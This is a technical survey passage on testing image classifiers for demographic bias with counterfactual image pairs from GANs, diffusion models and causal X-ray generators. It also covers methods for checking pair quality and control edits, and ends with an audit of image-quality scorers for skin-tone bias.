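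In tests, three publicly available research models all made the fewest errors on White faces overall. When the pose changed, one model did much worse on Black women than on the other groups, and when age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Differences between men and women were less consistent. The models were also much more likely to confuse two people of the same race and gender than two people from different groups.

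Liang and colleagues learned the race and gender directions from a classifier's labels on 100,000 images, which could introduce the sort of bias that Balakrishnan and colleagues had tried to avoid. Liang and colleagues also could not ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world. People tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own group, but the team saw no such bias in the ratings.

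### Sets made with diffusion models

Later researchers turned to diffusion models, which can generate whole scenes. For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) wrote captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" and varied the race, the gender and physical characteristics such as "old" or "tattooed". Changing two words in a caption would normally produce a completely different picture. To prevent this, they used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the diffusion model's attention maps from one caption while generating the image for another. These maps determine how strongly each word influences each part of the picture, so reusing them keeps the doctor in the same place and the room much the same.

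Reusing the maps for too many steps can block the intended change, and reusing them for too few lets the scene change. Howard and colleagues therefore tried 100 random settings for every set of captions and used automatic filters to choose among the results. They generated 5.4 million images and kept 170,832. In a sample, the share of images that matched their captions rose from about 91% before the last filter to about 97.5% after it.

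The generator still associated some occupations with particular groups. It produced no male midwives in the sample examined, and it gave farmers of every race darker skin. For "football player", it produced an American football player when the caption specified White, Black or Latino, but a soccer player when the caption specified Indian, Asian or Middle Eastern. A pair of football players could therefore differ in sport as well as race.

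Howard and colleagues used the images to test six models that search for pictures matching a description. For a neutral description such as "a doctor", each model selected the 12 best-matching images from a pool with equal numbers from 12 combinations of race and gender. The MaxSkew score is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the most overrepresented group's share of the selected images divided by its share of the pool. If that group supplies 3 of the 12 images instead of 1, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1.

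On the occupations set aside for testing, the average skew was 1.02 for CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, and 1.40 for ALIP, another model. CLIP's score is weak evidence of bias, although Howard and colleagues describe the skew in all six models as significant. Picking 12 images at random from 12 equally common groups would also give an average of about 1.02, because some group nearly always appears two or three times by chance. ALIP's score is clearly higher than that. Another problem with CLIP's result is that the researchers used CLIP to filter the images.

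Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *CounterFace*, built 11,821 pairs for testing face recognition. They generated faces with a diffusion model and edited 20 attributes, such as glasses, beards and skin tone, across four ethnic groups and two sexes. This produced 144,000 candidate pairs. Automated checks rejected pairs in which the picture looked distorted, the intended change was missing or another listed attribute had changed. Checking stopped for each combination of attribute and group once it had 75 good pairs.

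Ramesh and colleagues tested Amazon's Rekognition, Face++ and four open-source systems, with thresholds set so that 0.1% of pairs of different people would match. Adding a thick beard made Rekognition fail to recognise 40% of White women, 24% of East Asian men and 2.7% of White men. They suggest that beards are rarer among East Asian men than among White men in the training photographs.

Changing the skin tone had no effect on Rekognition and little on the others, so the systems usually still recognised a person after the change. This doesn't show that they are equally accurate for people with light and dark skin. The checks recorded only whether the skin had become lighter or darker, not by how much, so some changes may have been small.

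Two synthetic sets can give conflicting results for the same system. Ramesh and colleagues ran the open-source system ArcFace on the faces from Liang and colleagues. When the expression changed, it failed to recognise Black women 50% of the time, the highest rate of any group. On CounterFace, adding or removing a smile caused far fewer failures for Black women than for other groups. The sets differ in their generators, their edits and how strictly their makers controlled other changes, and nobody has established which difference explains the conflict. A group ranking from one synthetic set is therefore not enough to conclude that a system works worse for a particular group.

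In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of generator. They used StyleGAN3 to make 10,000 faces in five racial groups and a diffusion model to vary their pose, lighting and expression. They attribute 42% of the remaining bias in face recognition to lighting, but their figures are inconsistent. The accuracies they list for ArcFace run from 93.8% to 98.2%, a gap of 4.4 percentage points, but they report a gap of 6.3 points. The figures for the other two systems have the same problem, so it is better not to rely on the 42%.

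Synthetic faces are the natural choice for testing programs that detect synthetic faces. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) describes tests of five such detectors on faces from both StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion. Using two families of generator is a good precaution in other tests too, because a result that appears with only one may be an artifact of that generator.

### Synthetic faces or edited photographs

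Synthetic faces are most useful for building a balanced test set, because a generator can produce hundreds of faces with combinations of features that are rare in photographs. It can also vary three attributes together, which would be laborious with photographs. However, the tester has to collect all the labels for synthetic faces, while an edited photograph usually keeps its true label.

Balance is harder to achieve for groups that the generator rarely produces. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that four of the eight text-to-image models it audited produced no young Black women, and that the average share in the other four was 1.3%. That share would have been about 5.3% if age, sex and race had been unrelated in the generated faces. A tester can ask for such faces explicitly or move the latent codes towards them, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did to offset StyleGAN2's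 tendency to produce Caucasian-looking faces. But the results may be less varied or less realistic than those for other groups.

Filtering can also make the groups less comparable. In CounterFace, 76% of attempts to darken the skin of Indian women passed the checks, compared with 10% for East Asian women. The few pairs that pass may be unusually easy cases. The automated check of skin tone was right only 46.7% of the time on East Asian women, so some rejected pairs may have been good.

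Synthetic faces reduce privacy risks but don't eliminate them, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe such faces as free of these risks. Ramesh and colleagues generated their faces by putting celebrities' names in the prompts, and some of the results resemble real people, so the team shares the set only with approved researchers. A tester who starts from random codes avoids using names, but the generator can still occasionally reproduce a face from its training photographs.

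Generating images is cheap, and most of the money goes on checking them. The automated checks for CounterFace cost about $650, roughly a tenth of what Balakrishnan and colleagues paid their raters, but they made more errors. When people reviewed a sample of the pairs that had passed, a majority of the raters agreed with the automated checks on only 63% of them. Edited photographs need the same checking, so synthetic faces save money mainly because nobody has to find suitable photographs and get permission to use them.

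Synthetic grids are better for questions about several features at once, such as whether hair length or skin tone causes a classifier's mistakes. Edited photographs are better for deciding whether a classifier is ready for a particular use, because they can come from the same cameras and settings as the images it will classify. A tester who finds a difference on synthetic faces should try to reproduce it on edited photographs before acting on it, since some differences disappear on real images.

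## Making pairs when the attribute affects other features

A chest X-ray is harder to edit than a photo of a face because sex affects so much of what the X-ray shows. According to *Sex matters*, an article on computational models of the body, men's lungs are about 10–12% larger than women's, and a smaller difference remains between men and women of the same height. So if a tester edits a woman's X-ray to show a man, the lungs should get larger. But the amount of any fluid around the lungs should stay the same, because changing it might change the correct diagnosis.

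The tester needs to change everything that sex affects and nothing else. They can do this with a structural causal model, like the one in the car insurance example.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, follow a procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three steps:

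1. Abduction: infer what is particular to this patient, meaning whatever the model's equations leave unexplained.
2. Action: set the attribute to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on the attribute, keeping the particulars from the first step.

A toy model with invented numbers needs only two equations:

L = 5 + 0.5S + U_L

A = 80L − 100F + U_A

S is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. L is the volume the lungs would have without any fluid, and F is the volume of fluid, both in litres. A is the area of clear lung in the X-ray, in square centimetres. U_L and U_A stand for everything else about the patient and the picture.

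Suppose a woman has L = 4.8, F = 0.6 and A = 330. Abduction gives U_L = 4.8 − 5 = −0.2, so her lungs are slightly small for a woman, and U_A = 330 − (384 − 60) = 6. The action step sets S to 1. Prediction then gives L = 5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 5.3 and A = 424 − 60 + 6 = 370. The male version has larger lungs and the same 0.6 litres of fluid.

Without abduction, the tester would get an average man with 0.6 litres of fluid, whose L is 5.5 and whose A is 380. He would not be this patient's counterpart, because changing her sex would also have removed her small lungs.

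In an image generator, a code serves as U_A. An encoder computes the code from the original X-ray, and the generator produces a new X-ray from the same code and the new values of sex and lung volume.

### A causal graph for faces

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2022) applied the procedure to CelebA photographs in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*. They began with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Age affects grey hair, for example, so making a person older can also turn their hair grey, but turning their hair grey does not make them older.

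Dash and colleagues used a GAN with an encoder. The encoder turns an image and its attribute values into a code, and the generator turns a code and attribute values into a face. The discriminator is trained to distinguish real photographs paired with the encoder's codes from generated faces paired with the codes that produced them, which pushes the encoder and generator to agree. To make a pair, Dash and colleagues encoded a photograph, used the graph to work out the new attribute values, and generated a face from the old code and the new values. They compared this face with the rebuilt original instead of the photograph. People shown the two kinds of image could not tell them apart.

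Dash and colleagues then tested a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label, which records annotators' opinions. Its predictions were biased with respect to skin and hair colour. They scored bias as the share of pairs whose prediction flips to "attractive" minus the share whose prediction flips away from it, so opposite flips cancel out.

To reduce the bias, they retrained the classifier with an extra penalty, known as a regulariser:

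ordinary loss + λ(f(x_r) − f(x_c))²

Here f is the classifier's raw score, x_r is the rebuilt image, x_c is the counterfactual image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the two scores move apart, so training brings them together. Dash and colleagues report that this removed the biases they had found. But the same generator supplied the pairs for both training and testing, so the classifier may have improved less on pairs from other sources.

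The causal graph probably had little effect on that result, since skin and hair colour affect few other features of a face. It matters much more in medical images.

### Chest X-ray generators

Xing and colleagues built a generator called RadCF, which takes four attributes as inputs: the patient's sex, the patient's age, whether there is an effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front). It does not take race as an input. They compared RadCF with three other types of generator, using separate classifiers to check whether each edit had changed the intended attribute and preserved the others. The table gives the results for edits of sex.

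| Generator | Shows the intended sex (%) | Keeps the original effusion status (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 98.1 | 66.5 |
| Diffusion model | 74.3 | 85.4 |
| Flow model working on pixels | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| RadCF | 96.4 | 80.7 |

A flow model turns noise into an image along a continuous path that it can also follow backwards, which makes it convenient for abduction. RadCF is a flow model that works on a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels.

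RadCF has the best balance, but the effusion status still seemed to change in 19.3% of its images. Some of those cases are surely mistakes by the classifier that judged the images. But a tester who used these pairs on an effusion detector could easily attribute to sex a change in prediction that came from a change in the effusion.

Adapting an editor trained on written descriptions worked less well. When Xing and colleagues adapted such an editor to control the four attributes directly, it produced the intended sex in 54.7% of images. The method from *Causal-Adapter*, applied to the same editor, did so in 16.0%.

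RadCF's main practical advantage is that it can adapt to a new hospital's images with little data. After adapting to 5% of the images in a new collection, the generator successfully changed the beam direction 99.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for one trained from scratch on the same images.

In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) trained flow models on MIMIC-CXR, a widely used X-ray collection, with race as an input alongside sex, age and disease. They tested the edited images with a separate classifier for each attribute and measured its AUC, which is 100% if it separates the groups perfectly and 50% if it guesses. The race classifier scored 95.3% on real X-rays. When race was edited, its AUC differed from that figure by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.6 points for a generator from 2023. The disease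 classifier's AUC shifted by 0.3 points when race was edited and 0.02 when sex was edited, compared with 7.0 and 2.5 for the older generator. The new models controlled age slightly less well than the older generator did.

These results are much better, but we can't tell from them what the generator changed when it changed "race". A tester who edits a face can list the features that stand for race and look for them in the picture. This generator learned the features from recorded labels, so they could include differences between scanners or hospitals.

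Some testers will want to control a particular organ, for example by keeping the heart the same size when they change a patient's sex. *Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (2025) introduced a training method for such local changes. A segmentor, a network that outlines structures in an image, guides the training, and the user does not have to draw the organ's new outline by hand.

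### Whether the data determine the counterfactual image

A generator can pass all these checks and still produce the wrong counterfactual. Suppose an image has a single feature X, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and let U represent what is particular to each person. In one model, X equals U in both groups. In another, X equals U in group A and 1 − U in group B. Both models fit the data perfectly, but for a member of group A with X = 0.9, the first gives a counterfactual value of 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. No number of photographs could show which model is right, because nobody can photograph the same person as a member of both groups.

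A counterfactual is identifiable if every model that fits the data and meets the stated assumptions gives the same value for it. With a single feature, assuming that X always rises with U is enough to make the counterfactual identifiable. This assumption rules out the second model and means that a person at the 90th percentile in one group would also be at the 90th percentile in the other.

An image has thousands of dimensions, so "rises with U" no longer has an obvious meaning. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues replace this condition with optimal transport, which here means choosing the mapping from noise to images that has the smallest total squared distance. They prove that only one such mapping fits the data if the distributions are smooth enough and no hidden factor influences both the image and its recorded causes.

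The theory was tested on a problem with known answers. Each data point lay on an ellipse of unknown size and shape, and the model had to predict where the point would lie at a different angle. The average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier method under the same conditions.

The proof is an advance, but it does not guarantee that the edited X-rays are correct. Real anatomy might not follow the optimal transport rule, and observational data cannot show whether it does. It is also likely that a hidden factor affects both the recorded race and the look of the image. For example, one hospital might have an older scanner and treat more patients of one race. Xing and colleagues also assume that no such factors exist, and they concede that real data probably violate this assumption. On the X-rays, the optimal transport version edited race better but disease worse than an ordinary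 flow model did. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues think this may reflect hidden factors or a poor approximation to optimal transport.

### How the graph changes the verdict

The causal graph is itself an assumption. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three ways of deciding what else should change after an edit. The first holds every other attribute fixed, the second follows statistical associations in both directions, and the third follows only the arrows of a causal graph.

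In CheXpert, the X-ray collection used in the experiment, patients with an effusion were 63.1 years old on average, and those without were 58.7. An editor that relies on associations will therefore tend to make a patient look younger when it removes an effusion. An editor that uses a causal graph, in which age affects effusion and both affect lung volume, should expand the lungs and leave the apparent age unchanged. In the experiment, editing effusion changed the apparent age by an average of 9.7 years with the associational method and 3.8 years with the causal one.

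The causal method works only if the arrows in its causal graph point the right way. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed them in a test on coloured handwritten digits, the method performed about as badly as the worse of the other two methods on every measure.

A less extreme mistake can also change the result of a fairness test. In the X-ray graph that Ibrahim and colleagues used, sex has no arrow to lung volume, so editing sex should leave the lungs the same size. In the toy model, omitting that arrow means deleting 0.5S from the first equation. Suppose a classifier reports an effusion whenever the clear lung area is below 350 square centimetres.

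| | Original woman | Male version, sex affects lung volume | Male version, no such arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung volume without fluid (litres) | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Fluid (litres) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clear lung area (cm²) | 330 | 370 | 330 |
| Classifier's output | Effusion | No effusion | Effusion |

If the causal graph includes an arrow from sex to lung size, the classifier's prediction changes between the two images, and the classifier appears to miss fluid in men because their lungs are larger. Without the arrow, the classifier passes. Both tests use the same patient, classifier and edit of sex.

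Anatomy supports the arrow in this case, but it is harder to decide whether other arrows belong in the graph. Part of the difference in lung size comes from height, so the tester has to decide whether the male version should also be taller. Xing and colleagues considered an arrow from effusion to the direction of the X-ray beam, because very ill patients are more often X-rayed lying down. If the graph includes that arrow, removing the effusion from an image may also require changing the view of the chest.

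The tester should draw the graph with a clinician before seeing any results. If an arrow is in dispute, it is worth making one set of pairs with the arrow and one without, and reporting both flip rates.

### Skin lesions

For skin disease, the tester has to know how a condition would look on skin of another colour. Redness is a main sign of inflammation, but *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility* reports that it can be subtle or masked on darker skin. In atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema, redness may be almost absent. *Overview of Atopic Dermatitis in Different Ethnic Groups* advises doctors to look for swelling, warmth and scaling instead, though warmth does not show in a photograph. In patients of African descent, the condition also tends to affect different parts of the body and sometimes forms distinct bumps.

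Recolouring is therefore less safe here than for a smile detector. If the tester darkens only the skin around a rash, this may leave a bright red patch that would rarely occur on dark skin. Darkening the rash by the same amount can hide evidence of it without adding the signs that a real patient with dark skin would have. *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes* also measured more melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, inside rashes than in unaffected skin, a difference that a single shift in lightness would not reproduce.

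None of four recent projects on synthetic skin images supplies pairs showing how the same diagnosed lesion would really look on lighter and darker skin. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes 81,600 generated melanoma images, 850 for each of 96 combinations of sex, age group and Fitzpatrick type. Each image started from its own random noise, so the set contains balanced groups, not pairs. The skin doesn't become steadily darker with higher Fitzpatrick types in either the generated images or the real photographs the team examined.

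Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, came closer to pairs that differ only in skin tone. They removed the lesions from 309 photographs, then transplanted real lesions onto the healthy skin to make 80,427 images. The same lesion therefore appears on people with different skin tones, but the person and often the body part change too, and the method does not adjust the lesion to its new surroundings. They made another 185,400 images with a diffusion model that started from the healthy photographs and was prompted with a disease and a skin tone. Because the starting photograph has no lesion, the model generates a new one each time.

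Yang, Rezk and colleagues (2026) make true edited pairs in *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images*. Their method separates a photograph into a colourless image and a short colour code, then recombines the colourless image with a different code. An extra step keeps scars and ink marks from changing colour with the skin. But the code also captures the effects of lighting, camera settings and blood flow on the picture's colour, so if a classifier classifies the two images differently, the cause could be the camera's white balance rather than skin tone.

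Simulation gives a tester the most control over what differs between images. *S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) models skin in three dimensions, with separate layers, blood vessels, hairs and a growing lesion, and calculates how light would pass through it. A tester can darken the skin by raising the share of melanin-containing particles while keeping the lesion's shape and the lighting the same. The paper's 9,075 test images vary in this way, and networks that outline lesions did worse on them as the skin became darker, as they also do on real photographs. But the simulated lesions do not represent any specific disease, so they cannot show whether a classifier would miss melanoma or eczema on dark skin.

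### Generators that suppress rare combinations

A generator may also fail to make an edit because the result was rare in its training data. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) tried to add beards to photographs of women from CelebA. A separate classifier detected the change in 1.27% of the images from their own editor, C-VCE, and 74.83% of those from an older editor, L-DVCE. C-VCE had learned which attributes occur together and mostly left the women's faces unchanged. When it changed women into men, it removed makeup but kept long hair, because CelebA contains some long-haired men.

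This is a serious fault for a fairness test, although Oueslati and colleagues count it as a strength because the older editor's beards looked pasted on. If an edit leaves the image unchanged, the classifier's prediction cannot flip. Suppose a smile detector's prediction would flip for 40% of women after a successful beard edit. If only 1.27% of the edits succeed and the rest change nothing, the measured flip rate is about 0.5%, and the detector looks almost perfectly fair. The older editor has the opposite problem, because its artefacts could cause flips unrelated to beards.

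The causal procedure does not justify this suppression, because setting an attribute in the action step overrides its usual causes. A request for a bearded woman should produce one even if sex strongly affects who has a beard. The graph can specify that combination, but the image generator may have had too few training examples to produce it. Testers should therefore count how many edits succeeded in each group before calculating any flip rate. They should also have people check a sample, since a classifier trained on CelebA may itself fail to recognise a beard on a woman's face.

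## Checking that the pairs differ only in the protected attribute

Suppose a tester runs a smile detector on 1,000 image pairs. In 900 pairs, only the skin tone differs, and the detector's prediction changes in 4% of them. In the other 100, the edit has also changed something else, such as the shape of the mouth, and the prediction changes in 40%. These 100 faulty pairs account for 40 of the 76 changed predictions (53%) and raise the measured rate to 7.6%, nearly double the 4% rate for the sound pairs.

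Faulty pairs can also hide discrimination if the edit barely changes the photograph, as happened when researchers tried to add beards to women's faces with C-VCE. Jung and colleagues found that some of their edited photographs had barely changed, and that others had changed in features that should have stayed the same, including the one the classifier was supposed to detect.

Faulty pairs are more common for some groups than others. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that several portrait editors lightened the skin in 62–71% of their outputs, across every type of instruction tested. This happened to 72–75% of Indian and Black people, 54% of East Asian people and 44% of White people. If a tester used such an editor to change a person's sex, the editor would often lighten their skin too, especially if they had darker skin. A classifier that reacts to skin tone would seem to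 discriminate by sex, and more so among Black and Indian people.

### Human review

Jung and colleagues had five students check every pair in CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, their two sets of edited face photographs. The students looked at each original beside its edited version and marked the pair "correct" or "incorrect", following the list of ten features that could change with sex. A pair stayed in the set if at least three students marked it correct. A second panel of five then checked the remaining pairs, and the table gives the majority verdicts.

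| | CelebA-CF | LFW-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before review | 720 | 632 |
| Pairs kept | 230 | 144 |
| Sex changed correctly, second panel (%) | 96.5 | 98.6 |
| Other attributes preserved, second panel (%) | 96.0 | 93.8 |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because it averages the scores for three attributes: blond hair, grey hair and smiling. LFW-CF is meant for testing smile detectors, so the smile matters far more than the hair. In the worst case, if every pair had kept its hair colour, an average of 93.75% would mean that the smile had changed in 27 of the 144 pairs. That would be enough to explain the 18% flip rate of an ordinary smile detector on this set, so anyone who uses LFW-CF should check the smiles again.

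The second panel also saw the original photographs' labels on the screen, which may have encouraged agreement. Because it saw only the pairs the first panel had accepted, its scores don't show how many good pairs the first panel rejected.

Reviewers on the first panel spent at most about 11 seconds on each vote, on average. Jung and colleagues paid reviewers $18 an hour and spent $360 in total, which covers 20 hours of work, and the first panel had to cast 6,760 votes. In 11 seconds, a reviewer can notice a missing beard but might miss a slightly narrower smile.

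A majority vote among reviewers is a poor way to catch small changes. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 40% chance of noticing a new earring. There is a 32% chance that at least three notice it, but a 92% chance that at least one does. It is better to ask reviewers to point out any unintended change and to recheck every pair in which anyone finds one. A majority vote makes more sense for matters of judgement, such as whether a face now looks male.

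### Where the pixels changed

A program can find unintended changes outside the edited region by comparing the two images pixel by pixel. Chen and colleagues did this for FOCUS, their set of 480 images in which only the face was supposed to change. They used face-detection software to mark the face, then measured how much each edited image differed from its source photograph inside and outside that area. The mean difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside. In the median image, the difference inside was about eight times the difference outside.

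Averaging the pixel changes over the whole background can hide a small object. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an earring that covers 0.5% of the background and changes those pixels by 0.5 adds only 0.0025 to the average. The tester can avoid this by dividing the background into small squares and looking at the square that changed most.

A stricter approach is to accept or reject each image separately. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) did this with edited street scenes and everyday photographs. Its program outlines the object the instruction was meant to change and adds a small margin. It then lines up the edited image with the original, because editing sometimes shifts the whole picture slightly, and marks every pixel whose colour or surrounding structure has clearly changed. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside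 have changed. A fairness test needs a much lower limit than 30%, since the background should hardly change.

Neither method can catch an unwanted change inside the face. To find the shifted expressions in FOCUS, Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model label each face as smiling, neutral or serious, then compared each label with the most common one among the versions of the same photograph. They found shifted expressions in about 12% of the images.

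They then repeated one of their tests, in which a model chooses whom to ask for directions, using only images with the common expression. The groups ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94), but the rate at which the model chose each group changed by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Changed expressions therefore don't explain the overall pattern, though they could determine the order of two groups with similar rates.

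### Automatic attribute checks

Another easy check is to run a classifier on the edited images to see whether they show the intended attribute. For FOCUS, GPT-4o's answers on a sample of images matched the intended race 97.9% of the time and the intended sex every time. This shows that few of the edits failed outright, but not that they were restrained, because a caricature of a Black woman would pass too.

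Using a classifier to check that everything else stayed the same is riskier, because it may share the bias of the classifier under test. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ only in skin tone, and the smile detector under test flips on 40 of them. The tester checks the smiles with a second detector, which learned much the same bias from similar photographs. The second detector flips on 30 of those 40 pairs and on 10 others. The tester wrongly concludes that the edit altered the smile wherever the second detector flipped, and discards those 40 pairs. The detector under test flips on only 10 of the remaining 960, so its measured flip rate falls from 4% to 1%.

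Alavi (2026) gives a general form of this warning in *Peel, Don't Whack*. If a checker tends to reject valid edits that change the model's output, the pairs that pass will understate how much the model reacts to valid edits.

The safest remedy is to have people judge the feature the classifier is meant to detect. If that would cost too much, the tester can train the checker on photographs resampled so that the attributes are unrelated, for example with smiles equally common among men and women. This makes it harder for the checker to infer one attribute from another. The tester should also measure the checker's accuracy on real photographs from each group before trusting it.

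An edit can also pass automatic checks and look realistic without making the intended change. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Gurram (2026) used software to erase polyps, tumours and other findings from medical images. Every edit had to pass several automatic checks, including one by a network trained to spot edits. Two trainee physicians, who were not told which images had been edited, were little better than chance at picking them out. But in 54.7% of their readings of the edited images, they still reported the finding that was supposed to have been erased.

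Some of those reports may have been false alarms, but they are still a reason to ask reviewers of faces separately whether the picture looks edited and whether it shows the intended attribute.

### Soundness tests for a generator

A tester can also check the generator itself, which is useful when it will produce thousands of pairs. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues derive three tests from Judea Pearl's rules for counterfactuals in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023). Let f(x, a, a′) be the image the generator produces when it changes the attribute in image x from a to a′.

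- Effectiveness: f(x, a, a′) shows the attribute value a′.
- Composition: f(x, a, a) = x, so asking for the value that the image already has changes nothing.
- Reversibility: f(f(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x, so changing the attribute and then changing it back restores the original.

To test effectiveness, a classifier or a person judges the result. To test composition and reversibility, the tester measures the distance between the two images that should match, for instance as the average difference between their pixels. Monteiro and colleagues also repeat the operation several times, because errors too small to notice after one pass, such as a slight blur, may build up and become obvious after ten.

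The table shows how three imaginary generators would do on a photograph of a man without earrings.

| Generator | Effectiveness | Composition | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns every photograph unchanged | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Draws a random stranger of the requested sex | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Adds earrings when it turns a man into a woman, and removes them when it turns her back | Passes | Passes | Passes |

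The first generator, an example from *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024), shows why a tester needs all three scores. The third generator, like a CycleGAN that adds and removes earrings, passes on all three scores but still produces faulty pairs. To catch it, the tester also has to check the other attributes. Monteiro and colleagues change one attribute at a time and measure effectiveness separately for each, but this detects the earrings only if they are among the attributes measured.

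A perfect reversibility score can indicate a problem. If a generator removes a man's beard and then restores exactly the same beard, the beardless image must contain traces of the beard's shape, and a classifier might react to those traces. Monteiro and colleagues note that in most real cases it is hard to know whether the change should be reversible.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter version of the composition test that compares different ways of making the same changes. For example, changing a person's sex and then their age should give the same image as changing both at once.

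Composition works less well for diffusion models that use guidance, a setting that strengthens the requested change. Given an image of a man and a request for a man, a guided model may make him look more masculine. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the composition score for such models as ill-defined. A tester who uses a guided model still needs a control edit to measure how much the editing itself affects the classifier.

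### Control edits

A control edit uses the same tool as the real edit but leaves the protected attribute alone. The simplest kind is an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested this on 500 photographs. An image editor removed an object from each one, and a vision-language model then judged whether a given sentence fitted the picture. In a second run, the editor's instruction was to preserve everything. The table shows how often the model's answer differed from its answer for the original photograph.

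| | Object removed (%) | Nothing to change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, then explains | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Model reasons, then answers | 13.8 | 8.0 |

Removing the object added 5.8 percentage points in both cases. Without the control, the missing object would have seemed to matter more when the model reasoned first. The experiment did not involve protected attributes, but the same arithmetic applies to a flip rate.

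An editor will probably damage an image less when it has nothing to change than when it has to redraw a jaw, so this control may underestimate the effect of the editing. An edit of similar size in the same place is a closer match. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a "sham edit" of this kind, which runs the same region of the image through the same software but preserves the feature under study. If the real edit changes sex, the tester could alter a man's jaw and brow by about as much while keeping him equally masculine.

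Another check is to make the same edit somewhere else in the picture. For every lesion that Gurram erased, he made another copy with the lesion intact and a patch of the same shape erased elsewhere. If a model is as likely to stop reporting the lesion in this copy as in the one where the lesion was erased, it is reacting to the editing. Because the location of an edit might matter too, he made a third copy with a ring erased just outside the lesion. For skin tone, a similar control is to darken everything except the skin.

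### Xu's audit of image-quality scorers

Xu used that control in an August 2026 audit of four programs that score picture quality: LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Developers use such scores to choose training images for image generators and to pick the best of several generated pictures. If a program gave higher scores to one skin tone, it could affect who appears in the generated pictures.

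Xu started with 210 photographs of real faces and 54 faces from the image generator SDXL. Xu made seven versions of each by shifting the skin's lightness (L\*) by −15, −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 or 15 units, which gave 1,470 real and 378 synthetic images. The shifts changed nothing outside the skin and pushed no skin pixels beyond the range of displayable colours. Xu then compared each version's score with that of the unshifted image.

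Each scorer has a fidelity index, which is positive if both lightening and darkening lower the score. It also has an asymmetry, which is negative if darker versions score higher than lighter ones and positive if lighter ones score higher. Xu also simulated choosing the highest-scoring of four pictures and measured how far this moved the average skin tone, compared with choosing at random. The shift is in degrees of ITA, the skin-tone angle, and is negative if the skin is darker.

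| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, real | Shift from choosing the best of four, synthetic | Shift from choosing the best of four, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° (n.s.) |
| PickScore | −0.051 (n.s.) | −0.008 (n.s.) | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 (n.s.) | +0.016 (n.s.) | −0.2° (n.s.) | −1.3° (n.s.) |

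(n.s. = not statistically significant)

On the synthetic faces alone, LAION-Aesthetics seems to score darker skin much higher. On real faces the difference is much smaller and favors lighter skin. There, mainly, any change lowers the score. The original photograph scores about the best, and both lighter and darker versions score worse, with a fidelity index of +0.074. HPSv2 also reversed direction, and a shift of 14 degrees is not negligible. Xu considers HPSv2's asymmetries negligible because they are small, but the scorers appear to use different scales.

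The control edit supports Xu's reading of the results on real faces. Xu applied the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin in the same 210 photographs. For LAION-Aesthetics, the resulting penalty was 0.81 times the penalty for changing the skin (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19). For PickScore, it was 1.22 times (0.91 to 1.62). Both intervals include 1, so neither scorer clearly penalized changes to the skin more or less than changes to the rest of the picture.

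Two other controls, blurring and hue rotation, showed that only LAION-Aesthetics penalised all four kinds of edit. It penalised blurring about six times as heavily as a change of skin tone, while PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs. ImageReward gave slightly higher scores to pictures whose hue Xu had rotated. Blurring would therefore have been a misleading comparison here, and a tester should choose a control that resembles the real edit.

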